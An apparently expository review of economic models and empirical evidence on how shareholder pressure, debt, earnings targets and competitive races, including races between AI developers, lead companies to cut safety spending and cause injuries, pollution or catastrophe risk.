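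Michael Jensen, who co-wrote the earlier model of risk-shifting, argued by contrast that stock-market pressure stops managers from wasting shareholders' money. He pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment, which suggests that investors do value the future. Stein replies that his model also predicts this rise, because if managers approve only projects with unusually high returns, each approval is especially good news. Stein grants that pressure does good as well as harm, and that company accounts can't settle the matter because they don't show the spending most at risk of being cut. A better test is to look at safety itself, for example at injuries in companies that are about to miss an earnings forecast.

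### Racing to be first

A company with patient owners and sensible bonuses may still cut safety to stay ahead of a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this for AI. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between zero (no precautions) and one (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds, whatever precautions the losers took.

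A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e is called enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

In an example with e = 1 and µ = 1, two teams compete without knowing their own capability or their rival's. Both start at complete safety (s = 1) and have an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which raises its expected payoff by 0.01. The cut also adds a one-percentage-point risk of disaster if that team wins, but it wins only half the time, so this risk lowers its expected payoff by only 0.005. The team therefore makes the cut, and the other team does the same. They keep cutting until s = 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut are equal. Each team still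 has an even chance of winning, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50% and each team's expected payoff has halved.

With n teams, this process stops at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that number is above one. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

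| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk in every case. Adding teams usually raises it too, but can lower it when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

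Information about capabilities is dangerous because a team can use it to judge when it needs to take risks. If every team knows every team's capability, the best team always wins, and it takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the runner-up. It can be completely safe if its lead is at least e, but below that, it takes more risk as its lead shrinks.

Several of these results depend on the model's assumptions. Each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do, so the teams can't use what they know to reach or enforce an agreement. The race has one finish line, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' unfinished systems were also dangerous, each extra team would directly add risk. In the model, no customer, court or regulator rewards a careful team.

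A team can have high enmity, e, without hating its rivals. A company's e is one if its shareholders get nothing when a rival takes the market, while a fund with equal stakes in all the teams has an e of zero. A charity that wants humanity to benefit would have a low e if it trusted its rivals, but a high one if it thought they would misuse the technology.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI is, on average, bad for the firms themselves.

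Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition for the market speeds up AI development. In the model, three laboratories take AI from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the risk is about 4%. Each laboratory hurries partly to win the market and partly because it ignores the harm its speed does to the other two. Gan attributes 65% of the difference in risk to competition for the market, or 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

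Those percentages illustrate the model's logic more than they estimate real effects. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a forecasting group's scenario, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The more useful result is that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three, because the others slow down only partly. The common rule still leaves out the public's losses, so even companies that cooperated perfectly might move too fast for everyone else.

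### When rivals can hold back

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI companies need not race to the bottom on safety. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet regulation, liability and customers' demands keep their safety standards at a level most people accept. The advantage of being first may be smaller than companies think, since a latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

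"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make it easier for developers to be careful together: trust that the others will be careful, large gains if everyone is, a small loss from being the only careful one, a small gain from being the only careless one, and heavy losses if everyone is careless. Suppose, for example, that each of two developers gets 10 if both are careful and 2 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the other gets 12. Each developer then does better by being careless, whatever the other does, so trust alone gives neither a reason to be careful. If a fine reduces the lone careless developer's 12 to 9, being careful becomes the better choice for a developer that is more than two-thirds sure the other will be careful too. If customers also reward the lone careful developer, so that it gets 1 instead of 0, being more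 than half sure is enough.

Askell and colleagues therefore recommend joint research, outside oversight, rewards for meeting standards, and correcting companies' false beliefs about how reckless their rivals are. They stress that companies can agree on a minimum level of safety and still compete on everything else. Such agreements are subject to competition law, which forbids agreements that harm customers, such as price fixing.

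*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks whether two companies that care only about profit would slow down without mutual trust or government intervention. Each company can see what the other is doing and change its own speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, slower than the companies' top speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

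If racing carries little danger, both companies race. If the danger is high, always racing at full speed is no longer stable, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. Both can then settle at the pace of safety knowledge. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its current profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, because slowing down would give up its lead for only a short period of safety. If the rival will also slow down once it has caught up, the leader does better to slow down and wait for it.

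Secrecy makes cooperation harder. A company that can develop an AI system internally without its rival knowing can build a lead before the rival responds, and in the middle range cooperation survives only if the rival finds out soon enough. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that companies that would each stop if the other did can end up in a war of attrition when neither can reliably tell whether the other has stopped. In Gan's model, laboratories that publish every finding immediately slow down to the coordinated pace, since none of them can get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safest, but the teams in their model couldn't respond to one another. Real developers release AI systems repeatedly and watch each other closely, so the later models probably describe them better on this point.

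### When competition makes companies more careful

Competition can also delay a risky product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release an AI system now, or test it privately and release it later. An early release wins a larger share of the market and reveals whether the system is safe. If being first is valuable and private tests are good, both may release early even though waiting would increase their joint profits. If their systems are very similar and private tests are poor, each would like the other to go first and discover any danger, so both may wait longer than would maximize their joint profits. This delay may benefit the public if an unsafe system would do great harm.

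*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which competition directly increases spending on safety. Several companies, such as travel agencies, rent the same AI model and use it to serve customers. When it gives bad advice, the agency that used it pays for the mistake. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and takes business from the others, so the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits. The supplier of the AI model may spend too little on safety, because its fees capture only part of the benefit.

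Tsoy limits this result to lesser errors and excludes catastrophes. The result holds only if accidents are common enough to show up in a company's costs and the company pays for them. Klein and Leffler's model of reputation requires much the same conditions. Competition may therefore make chatbots more polite and reliable while shortening the tests for rare disasters.

### Telling rivalry from shareholder pressure

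The models of races also apply to laboratories without shareholders. Armstrong and colleagues refer only to "teams", and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies a two-player race to the United States and China. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and that they responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game can't show how large the effect is in a company, but it does show that being behind can lead people to choose the unsafe option even without pressure from shareholders.

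One way to tell the causes apart in these models is to look at what the company cuts. Stein's manager cuts spending that investors can't see, even if the cut saves no time. A racing company cuts whatever delays its product, including precautions that are cheap and visible to everyone. So a company that keeps a steady launch schedule while letting its equipment decay looks like a case of short horizons, while one that spends heavily on safety research but halves the time for testing looks like a case of rivalry.

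Timing also helps distinguish pressure from investors from pressure from rivals. Investor pressure should be strongest before an earnings report, a share sale or a possible takeover, and pressure from rivals when a competitor is about to release something better. If a monopoly neglects safety, the cause can't be a race with rivals. If all companies willingly slow down under a single industry-wide rule, rivalry was probably the main cause. Companies that profit because outsiders bear the harm would resist or evade the rule.

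Pressure from investors and pressure from rivals can also strengthen each other. A developer that needs billions of dollars for computing power has to show investors that it is ahead, so a rival's release may frighten its managers mainly because a funding round is coming. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies are less likely to hold back together when they discount future profits more heavily. Investors who want quick returns could therefore push companies into a race that patient owners might have avoided. A nonprofit that raises money from the same investors could face the same pressure.

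## Experiments and surveys with managers, directors and investors

Stein's model predicts that managers will cut useful spending to please investors, but the cuts investors can't identify don't show up in company accounts. Researchers can instead ask managers what they would do, or test whether people choose to profit when doing so harms someone else. These methods reveal more about motives than accident records do, because researchers can change one thing, such as a person's role, and keep the rest the same.

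### Finance executives and earnings targets

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 finance executives, most of them chief financial officers. They asked what the executives' companies might do if they looked likely to miss an earnings target near the end of a quarter. Among executives of listed companies, 79.9% agreed that their company might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55.3% agreed that it might delay a new project, even at a small loss of value. Only 7.9% said it might alter an accounting assumption.

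Another question tested how much an earnings forecast, the profit per share that stock analysts expect, affects whether a company starts a project. The forecast is $1.90 a share. The project is worth doing because it returns 16% and the company's capital costs 12%, but it would take ten cents a share off this quarter's earnings. If the company would otherwise earn $2.00, and so could start the project and still meet the forecast, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. If it would otherwise earn exactly $1.90, and so would miss the forecast by starting the project, the average fell to 59%.

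If the company would otherwise earn only $1.40, the average chance was even lower, at 52%. That surprised the researchers, because such a company will miss the forecast whatever it does. Executives may be trying to avoid reducing earnings further in a bad quarter, or to save cash, as well as to meet the forecast.

The researchers also asked executives how much value they would give up to avoid uneven earnings. Seventy-eight percent said they would give up some (52% a small amount, 24% a moderate amount and 2% a large amount).

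In interviews with 20 executives, Graham and colleagues heard an explanation much like Stein's, that investors assume most companies can "find the money" to reach a target, so a company that misses by a cent or two must have hidden problems. One executive added that auditors can question a company's accounting but can't easily challenge ordinary spending decisions. Fifteen of the 20 thought that every company would or should take such steps to reach a target, within the accounting rules and if the sacrifice wasn't too large.

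But the stock market can't be the only source of this pressure. Of the few respondents from private companies, 86.4% said they might cut discretionary spending, slightly more than at listed companies. The finance chief of one private company said it had to smooth its earnings to keep its bank from getting nervous. Companies with low credit ratings were also more willing to delay a project than those with high ratings (66% versus 45%). Lenders and a shortage of money may therefore have some of the same effects as impatient shareholders.

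The survey is weaker evidence about safety than about earnings, because nobody asked the executives about safety, and those who said they would cut "discretionary spending" may have been thinking of advertising. Only about a tenth of those approached replied. Executives may have repeated what they learned in business school, though they had little reason to invent behaviour that makes them look bad. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, by the same researchers, contends that chasing earnings targets destroys more value than recent high-profile frauds did. But the survey recorded sacrifices only as small, moderate or large, so the comparison depends on assumptions about how many dollars each category represents.

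### Directors who believe the law ties their hands

A finance executive who cuts maintenance may expect nobody to get hurt, but *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility* (Rose, 2007) made the harm explicit. Rose recruited 34 directors of very large American companies at a training seminar and gave them two imaginary cases. Half of them, chosen at random, voted as directors of a listed corporation, and the rest voted as partners in a private partnership.

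In one case, a gap in federal rules briefly allowed the firm to cut down one of Oregon's last old-growth forests. In the other, a plastics factory released two toxins at 50 parts per million. A new rule limited one of them to 25 parts per million. University studies had found the other just as dangerous above that level, but no rule covered it. In both cases, lawyers, accountants and an independent actuarial firm had concluded that the harmful option would earn more, even after allowing for bad publicity.

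| Role | Voted to spare the forest | Voted to limit the unregulated toxin |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate director (17 people) | 1 (6%) | 2 (12%) |
| Partner (17 people) | 7 (41%) | 14 (82%) |

In interviews afterwards, every participant recognised the ethical problem. Nearly all of those voting as directors said they voted as they did because of their legal responsibility to shareholders, and most found the result upsetting. One said personal feelings alone were no reason to "violate my responsibility to owners." Partners who thought companies should protect society were more likely to limit the toxin, but such beliefs made no difference to how directors voted.

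The groups are small, but the difference over the toxin is far too large to attribute to chance. The evidence on the forest is weaker than Rose reports. He gives a probability below 0.1% that a gap that large would arise if the role had no effect, but a standard chi-square test on the same counts gives about 1.5%.

Participants may also have wanted to look good. Rose checked for this by asking how most others in the same role would vote, since people sometimes attribute to others what they won't admit about themselves. Although 82% of the partners had voted to limit the toxin, only 47% expected most other partners to do so. Among the directors, 6% expected most other directors to limit it. So even if the partners' guesses are closer to what they would really do, the two roles still differ widely.

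Rose concludes that ethics training will have little effect and that the law has to change. But the directors thought the law was stricter than it is in practice. The business judgment rule would protect a board that limited the toxin and defended the decision as good for the company. The experts' calculations in Rose's cases made that defence harder, but one director still used it. He voted against the harmful option both times, arguing that the estimates were probably wrong and left out long-term damage. He was the only director who served as a social responsibility officer. Such estimates are nearly always open to doubt in a real boardroom, so better legal advice might achieve part of what Rose wants from new law.

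The experiment also changed more than the legal duty. Unlike partners, directors give up other people's money, and many people would hesitate to do that whatever the law said. Partners can also be personally liable for their firm's debts, although none of them mentioned this as a reason. Repeating the experiment with directors of a public benefit corporation, who may lawfully weigh public health against profit, would help to separate the effect of the law from reluctance to spend other people's money.

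Real boards also rarely get such a clear choice. The directors in Rose's study learned in one paragraph that the toxin was dangerous, unregulated and expensive to remove. In a large company, that information has to pass through engineers, lawyers and managers who may have reasons to soften it.

### Bargaining over harm to others

Rose's participants made no real profit and did no real harm, but Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, used real money and real mice to test whether trading makes people more willing to harm a third party. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, and the experimenters bought and kept those that participants saved. Participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in poisonous gas.

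In an experiment by Falk and Szech, 46% of people who decided alone took €10 and let a mouse die. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. In that version, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. When more buyers and sellers took part, the price of a mouse's life fell much further. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

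Breyer and Weimann (2014) objected in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* that a shopper normally accepts or rejects a set price, so the people who decided alone were the ones in a typical market situation. They also pointed out that about as many mice died when people decided alone (45.9%) as when two people bargained (47.7%).

Falk and Szech had replied that if 45.9% of people will accept €10, both members of a pair will do so only 21.1% of the time (45.9% of 45.9%), so more than twice as many mice died through bargaining as would be expected. Breyer and Weimann answered that the two don't have to split the money equally. Someone who insists on €14 can make a deal with someone who will take €6. The proper comparison therefore requires everyone's minimum price, not just the share of people who would accept €10.

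Breyer and Weimann also complained that Falk and Szech had changed several things at once. People who decided alone did so once, while those who bargained did so ten times. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) separated the effect of bargaining from that of repetition in an experiment with students in Zurich. Students could take up to 20 Swiss francs, but then the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table shows how many would accept 10 francs or less.

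| | One round | At least once in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The gap between people who decided alone once and people who bargained ten times was almost exactly the one Falk and Szech found. Repetition accounted for it, since bargaining made no significant difference when the number of rounds was the same.

Part of the effect of repetition comes from the scoring, since ten rounds give each person ten chances to accept a low price. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the figure was about 57% with or without bargaining, still well above the 41% or 42% for a single round. People didn't become steadily more selfish over the rounds. Among those who decided alone ten times, about 40% named the same price throughout. Most of the others were stricter in some rounds than in others, perhaps because behaving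 well in one round made them feel entitled to behave worse in another.

That pattern matters more for safety than the average does. A manager who decides every month whether to postpone an inspection also has many chances to give in, and one postponement may be enough for an accident. The experiment is only a loose parallel, however. A student who refused the money gave up at most 20 francs, while a manager who refuses to postpone spending may risk a promotion. The student also knew that taking the money would cancel the donation, whereas a manager can tell herself that an accident will probably never happen.

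Other evidence suggests that some buyers and sellers will pay to avoid harming third parties. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a laboratory market in which firms could make a product cheaply and harm third parties, or spend more and reduce the harm. Many firms in their Swiss experiment chose the less harmful method, and many consumers paid extra for products made that way. But consumers can do this only if they can tell which products are less harmful.

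### What investors will pay to own a better company

Shareholders might restrain a company if they cared enough about the people it harms. In *The moral preferences of investors*, Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2025) measured how much investors care by auctioning shares in invented companies to people online. Some companies gave part of their profits to charity, some reduced a planned payment to charity, and the rest did neither. The researchers used real money and excluded anyone who got a question wrong in a quiz about the rules.

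On average, participants valued each dollar that a company gave to charity, or took from it, at about 61 cents. Suppose a company earns $1 a share, gives 40 cents of that to charity and pays out the rest. An investor who cared only about money would bid up to 60 cents for a share, while one with the average valuation would bid up to about 84 cents. When the amount given or taken doubled, its effect on the bid also doubled.

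Shareholders who gave outsiders' losses a weight of 0.61 when voting would approve the safety programme in the earlier disaster example, which requires a weight above three eighths (0.375). They would still choose "dirty" in Hart and Zingales's example, where rejecting it requires a weight above five sixths (about 0.83).

But Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that people in the auctions wanted to own a company that matched their values, whether or not owning it did any good. In one version, the company's payment to charity went ahead whoever bought the share, while in another it depended on the participant buying it. Someone who wanted to help the charity should have bid more in the second version, yet bids were about the same. Many participants were also willing to overpay for a share in a generous company, where the extra money went to the experimenters, but were much less willing to donate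 to the charity directly.

An investor with this attitude can feel better by selling her shares in a harmful company, but the company carries on under other owners. If enough investors sold, the company might have to pay more for capital, though Bonnefon and colleagues cite research finding that this effect is small. While she holds the shares, her wish to own a decent company gives her a reason to vote for safer policies. It doesn't give her a reason to buy a dangerous company to reform it, which fits the asymmetry behind Hart and Zingales's amoral drift.

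The researchers found similar results when they multiplied the sums by five, and when they recruited college graduates who reported using an online trading platform. This partly addresses the concern that people are generous only with small sums, though even the larger sums were far less than most people's retirement savings.

However, the bidders were spending their own money, while the institutions that hold most American public stock invest other people's. The bidders also knew to the cent what each company gave or took. Investors in a real company may not know that its product is dangerous, especially if its managers have withheld the evidence.

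## Statistical studies of financial pressure and safety

Not all finance executives who say they might cut spending to reach an earnings target do so, and the cuts may not hurt anyone. Injury records can show whether people get hurt. American employers must log serious injuries, and researchers have matched these logs to the accounts of the companies that own the workplaces.

### Injuries at companies that just reach a forecast

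*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) uses logs collected by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. The sample covers 868 firms from 2002 to 2011, with 35,350 yearly records from individual factories, shops and warehouses. It excludes financial firms and regulated industries.

Caskey and Ozel compared each firm's earnings per share with the analysts' forecast. They suspected that firms that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents had strained to do so. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives the median injury rate in this group as 4.24 per 100 employees a year, against 3.69 at all other firms. In their own summary, *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure*, Caskey and Ozel put the gap at 5% to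 15% after allowing for other differences between firms.

Among the other firms, the most important comparison is with those that narrowly missed the forecast. A firm that misses by a cent probably has similar orders and cash to one that beats the forecast by a cent, but the second is more likely to have found the extra cents by cutting costs or pushing workers harder. Caskey and Ozel's results don't fit two other explanations for the injuries. If bad business caused them, firms that missed the forecast should have at least as many as firms that just succeeded, and if busy factories did, firms that beat it comfortably should have the most.

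Some firms that narrowly missed the analysts' forecast will also have put pressure on their workers, and some that met it will have done so only by persuading the analysts to lower it. Both would make the measured gap smaller than the true effect of pressure.

Caskey and Ozel looked for two ways in which pressure might lead to injuries, one of which is a heavier workload. Among firms that just reached the forecast, 10% more output per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries, compared with other firms. At that rate, doubling output per employee would explain only a 10% gap in injuries, so workload, at least as they measured it, can't account for much.

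The other is lower spending on things like training and supervision. Injuries were higher at firms that only just reached the forecast and had made unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Companies don't report safety spending separately, so the researchers used general overheads per employee instead, which also include advertising and office costs.

The gap was smaller where injuries cost the firm more. Among firms that just reached the forecast, injury rates were about 6.4% lower in heavily unionised industries than in others, and nearly 5% lower in states with expensive workers' compensation insurance. Firms that relied on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record, also did better. This suggests that managers respond to what an injury costs the firm, as the basic model of deterrence predicts, though it doesn't show that they calculate that cost. In *Earnings Expectations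 and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel suggest that managers and workers lose sight of safety because the target is close and an injury seems unlikely. Ozel told Magelssen more bluntly, in *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (2017), that managers acting for investors "might decide to risk injuries".

### Pollution in the same years

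Thomas, Yao and colleagues (2022) applied the two-cent test to toxic chemicals. According to UCLA Anderson Review, American firms released 15% more of them when they met or just beat the forecast than when they missed it badly or beat it easily. Production didn't rise abnormally in those years, so the firms were probably saving on filters and waste treatment. They didn't release more ozone or lead, which the authorities monitor in real time. The firms made cuts where nobody would notice quickly, as Stein's model of short horizons predicts. Firms with good environmental ratings increased their releases by more than firms with poor ones, perhaps because regulators were more lenient with firms that had a good record.

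The Smith School of Business' *Profit vs Planet* describes similar research in China, which found that companies under pressure to meet earnings targets emitted more sulphur dioxide, especially where monitoring and enforcement were weak. The increase came from state-owned enterprises whose shares trade on the stock market, so the problem can occur without private control, though it may require an earnings target.

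### Debt and shortage of cash

Companies may also neglect safety because they can't afford it. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, examined injuries at 2,251 firms from 2002 to 2009. They compared each workplace with itself in different years, so that lasting differences between workplaces, such as a foundry and a bakery, wouldn't distort the result. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22 cents per dollar of assets), injuries the next year were 5.6% higher, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but that relation disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself.

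Since debt might only be a sign of some other problem, Cohn and Wardlaw looked for events that changed a firm's cash for reasons unrelated to safety. They compared workplaces owned by the affected firms with similar workplaces owned by unaffected firms.

| Event | Workplaces affected | Estimated fall in injuries if cash flow rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary tax cut in 2004 on foreign profits brought home | Those of firms with foreign profits | 8.7% |
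| The credit freeze of 2007–2008 | Those of firms with much debt due within a year | 11.9% |
| Swings in the price of oil | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | 8.4% |

The actual effects were smaller than these percentages suggest, because a standard deviation of cash flow is a very large change. The tax cut and the credit freeze each changed cash flow by roughly 30% of a standard deviation and injuries by less than 4%. The tests also differ in quality. Injury trends at the two groups of workplaces already differed before the credit freeze, and the oil test covers 150 workplaces owned by 19 firms. Still, all three results point in the same direction, and Cohn and Wardlaw argue that a single hidden factor would not easily explain them all.

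They also found that firms lost market value after their injury rates rose, by very roughly $100,000 per injury. They warn against taking the figure too literally, since bad management could cause both the injuries and the loss of value. If it is even approximately right, shareholders didn't gain from these injuries, and firms short of cash were giving up precautions that would have paid for themselves later. That is a different failure from leaving victims to bear the cost.

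*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety worsened after companies broke a condition of their loans and creditors gained power over them. It attributes the decline to the creditors' demands for cost cuts, although lenders could in principle protect their loans by insisting on safety. An older study by Filer and Golbe found fewer OSHA violations at indebted firms, but Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that a firm can become more dangerous without breaking a rule.

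### Airline profits and accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied accidents at 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. An airline whose operating profit margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, one standard deviation, could expect 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. For an airline with the average accident rate of the 1980s, that meant a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

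The basic estimate is only borderline statistically significant. It became larger and more precise when Nancy Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, which counts against the idea that good management explains both profits and safety. The effect seemed to come mostly from small airlines. There was no clear effect at large ones, possibly because they can borrow more easily in a bad year or because inspectors watch them more closely.

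A later study by Peter Madsen found a different pattern. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that Madsen examined 915 accidents at 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The risk was highest when an airline's profit was close to its target, and fell by 7% for every 10% that profit deviated from the target in either direction. This resembles Caskey and Ozel's result, but Madsen judged airlines against their own recent performance instead of a stock-market forecast, so the pressure could come from managers' own goals. Madsen's result also conflicts with Nancy Rose's, since his implies that an airline doing much worse than usual should be relatively safe, and hers implies that it should be relatively dangerous. Rose's data begin two decades before the deregulation of American airlines in 1978 and Madsen's begin after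 it, which may explain some of the difference, but the shape of the relation is not settled.

### When investors' attention protects people

Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, the opposite of what might be expected if analysts' forecasts put workers in danger. In 31,336 yearly workplace records from 2002 to 2011, having many analysts (the 75th percentile) rather than few (the 25th) was associated with a 16% lower injury rate. The estimate depends heavily on the method, and the smallest is less than a quarter of the largest.

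Large, well-run companies attract more analysts, so Bradley and colleagues also studied 16 brokerage closures and mergers, after which companies lost an analyst for reasons unrelated to their factories. Injury rates at these companies' workplaces ended up 33% higher than at comparable workplaces. The direction of the effect is informative, but its size is hard to believe, because it would mean that losing typically one analyst raised injury rates more than any financial shock that Cohn and Wardlaw measured.

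The researchers also found evidence of how analysts might improve safety. Management and analysts discussed workplace safety in 2,273 of 24,971 earnings calls, and were more likely to do so at companies with more analysts. Those companies were also more likely to tie executives' pay to safety. The version later published in *Management Science*, also titled *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, reports that the link between analyst coverage and safety was stronger where unions were weak or the company's internal governance was poor, so analysts may partly substitute for other forms of oversight.

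These results are compatible with Caskey and Ozel's because the studies measure different things. The number of analysts measures how closely outsiders watch a company all year, while a narrowly met forecast indicates that managers probably strained to meet it that year. Suppose a company with few analysts has eight injuries per 100 workers in an ordinary year and nine in a strained one, while a company with many analysts has seven and eight. Injuries rise at both companies in the strained year, but the company with more analysts still has fewer. When Bradley and colleagues included both measures in the same regression, both effects remained.

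Stein's model suggests the same explanation, since analysts who ask about injury rates make cuts to safety harder to hide. Investors can also apply pressure deliberately. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2026) finds that firms reduced their production-related emissions after environmental activist investors targeted them. Other investors push the opposite way. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a 2023 article by Qian, Crilly and colleagues found that the employee injury rate was 10% higher at companies under attack from short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

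### Other explanations for the link

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) shows that higher production can cause injuries without any pressure from investors. When world metal prices rose, American metal mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules, because time spent on safety now meant giving up more valuable output. But injuries fell when a mine's owners received extra cash that didn't change what the mine could earn by producing more. A boom can therefore make a company safer by giving it money or more dangerous by making it hurry, which may be why studies of profit and safety often disagree. Higher production is a weaker explanation for the gap Caskey and Ozel found, since firms that easily beat their forecasts had fewer injuries.

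The injury data come from employers, who can leave injuries out. Managers under pressure to meet a forecast have no obvious reason to report injuries more fully, so under-reporting would probably make the gap Caskey and Ozel found too small. It is a bigger problem for the result on analysts, because a company that analysts watch closely might record fewer injuries without having fewer. Such distortions can be large. In airline data, Nancy Rose found that international flights had only 1% to 5% as many reported safety incidents as comparable domestic ones, probably in part because regulators found it harder to notice missing reports. She therefore relied mainly on accidents, which are difficult to conceal.

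Accidents cost money, so they might also cause financial pressure rather than result from it. Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries followed high debt by one or two years but were unrelated to debt in the same year or later years. Nancy Rose likewise compared accidents with the previous year's profits. If injuries were driving the financial results in Caskey and Ozel's study, the extra injuries would tend to appear among firms that missed their forecasts.

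A harder objection is that some managers may be aggressive about everything, and would hit their forecasts and drive their workers hard even in a company without outside shareholders. Caskey and Ozel had no event like the brokerage closures, which changed the pressure on firms and nothing else. Their finding therefore fits Stein's model well but doesn't prove that pressure to meet forecasts caused the injuries. Injuries also fell after private-equity firms bought listed companies, which is some further evidence of a causal link, though a buyout changes much more than the earnings target.

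### From common injuries to rare disasters

Most of these studies count sprains, cuts and falls, but the most feared industrial accidents are explosions and poisonings. The engineer Herbert Heinrich argued that minor and major accidents share the same causes. *Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality* (2018) defends this view with the finding that American workplace accidents follow a power law, meaning that with each doubling in severity, accidents become rarer by the same factor. It concludes that reducing minor accidents will also reduce major ones.

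That conclusion doesn't follow from the pattern alone, because different processes can produce a power law. A company can also prevent many injuries with better floors and a speed limit for forklifts without ever inspecting its pipes for corrosion. BP's Texas City refinery had a low injury rate before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005.

Counting disasters directly would be better, but there are too few of them. Even in Nancy Rose's sample, the average airline had a fatal accident only once in six years. Her estimate of the effect of profits was larger for fatal accidents than for accidents in general, but much less precise. Suppose a serious explosion happens at one plant in 10,000 each year, and financial pressure doubles that risk. A study with an 80% chance of detecting this, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 235,000 yearly plant records under pressure and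 as many without it, while Caskey and Ozel had 35,350 in all.

A low injury rate is weak evidence about the risk of a disaster, but the evidence linking financial pressure to injuries may still apply to disasters. A firm that cuts spending on maintenance and training to meet a forecast can cause both a crushed hand this year and an explosion ten years later. The injury is recorded in a log that analysts, insurers and unions can read, but the gradual weakening of a pipe isn't. If managers cut what investors can't see, they have even more reason to cut pipe inspections.

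## Comparisons of companies with different owners and liability

Earnings forecasts and debt change how much pressure companies face, even when their owners have similar goals. To find out whether the owners themselves matter, researchers compare companies with different kinds of owners, or follow the same nursing home or reactor after its owner changes. They can also study companies that keep the same owners while the law changes how much of the damage those owners must pay for.

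The main difficulty is that buyers do not choose sites at random. A badly run nursing home may attract a bidder, and its patients would die at a higher rate whoever owned it. The better studies therefore measure how a site changes after a sale and subtract the change over the same years at similar sites that kept their owners. If injuries fall by 10% at factories with new owners and by 4% at the others, the studies attribute about six percentage points of the fall to the sale. This estimate may still be wrong, because buyers may have picked sites that were about to change anyway.

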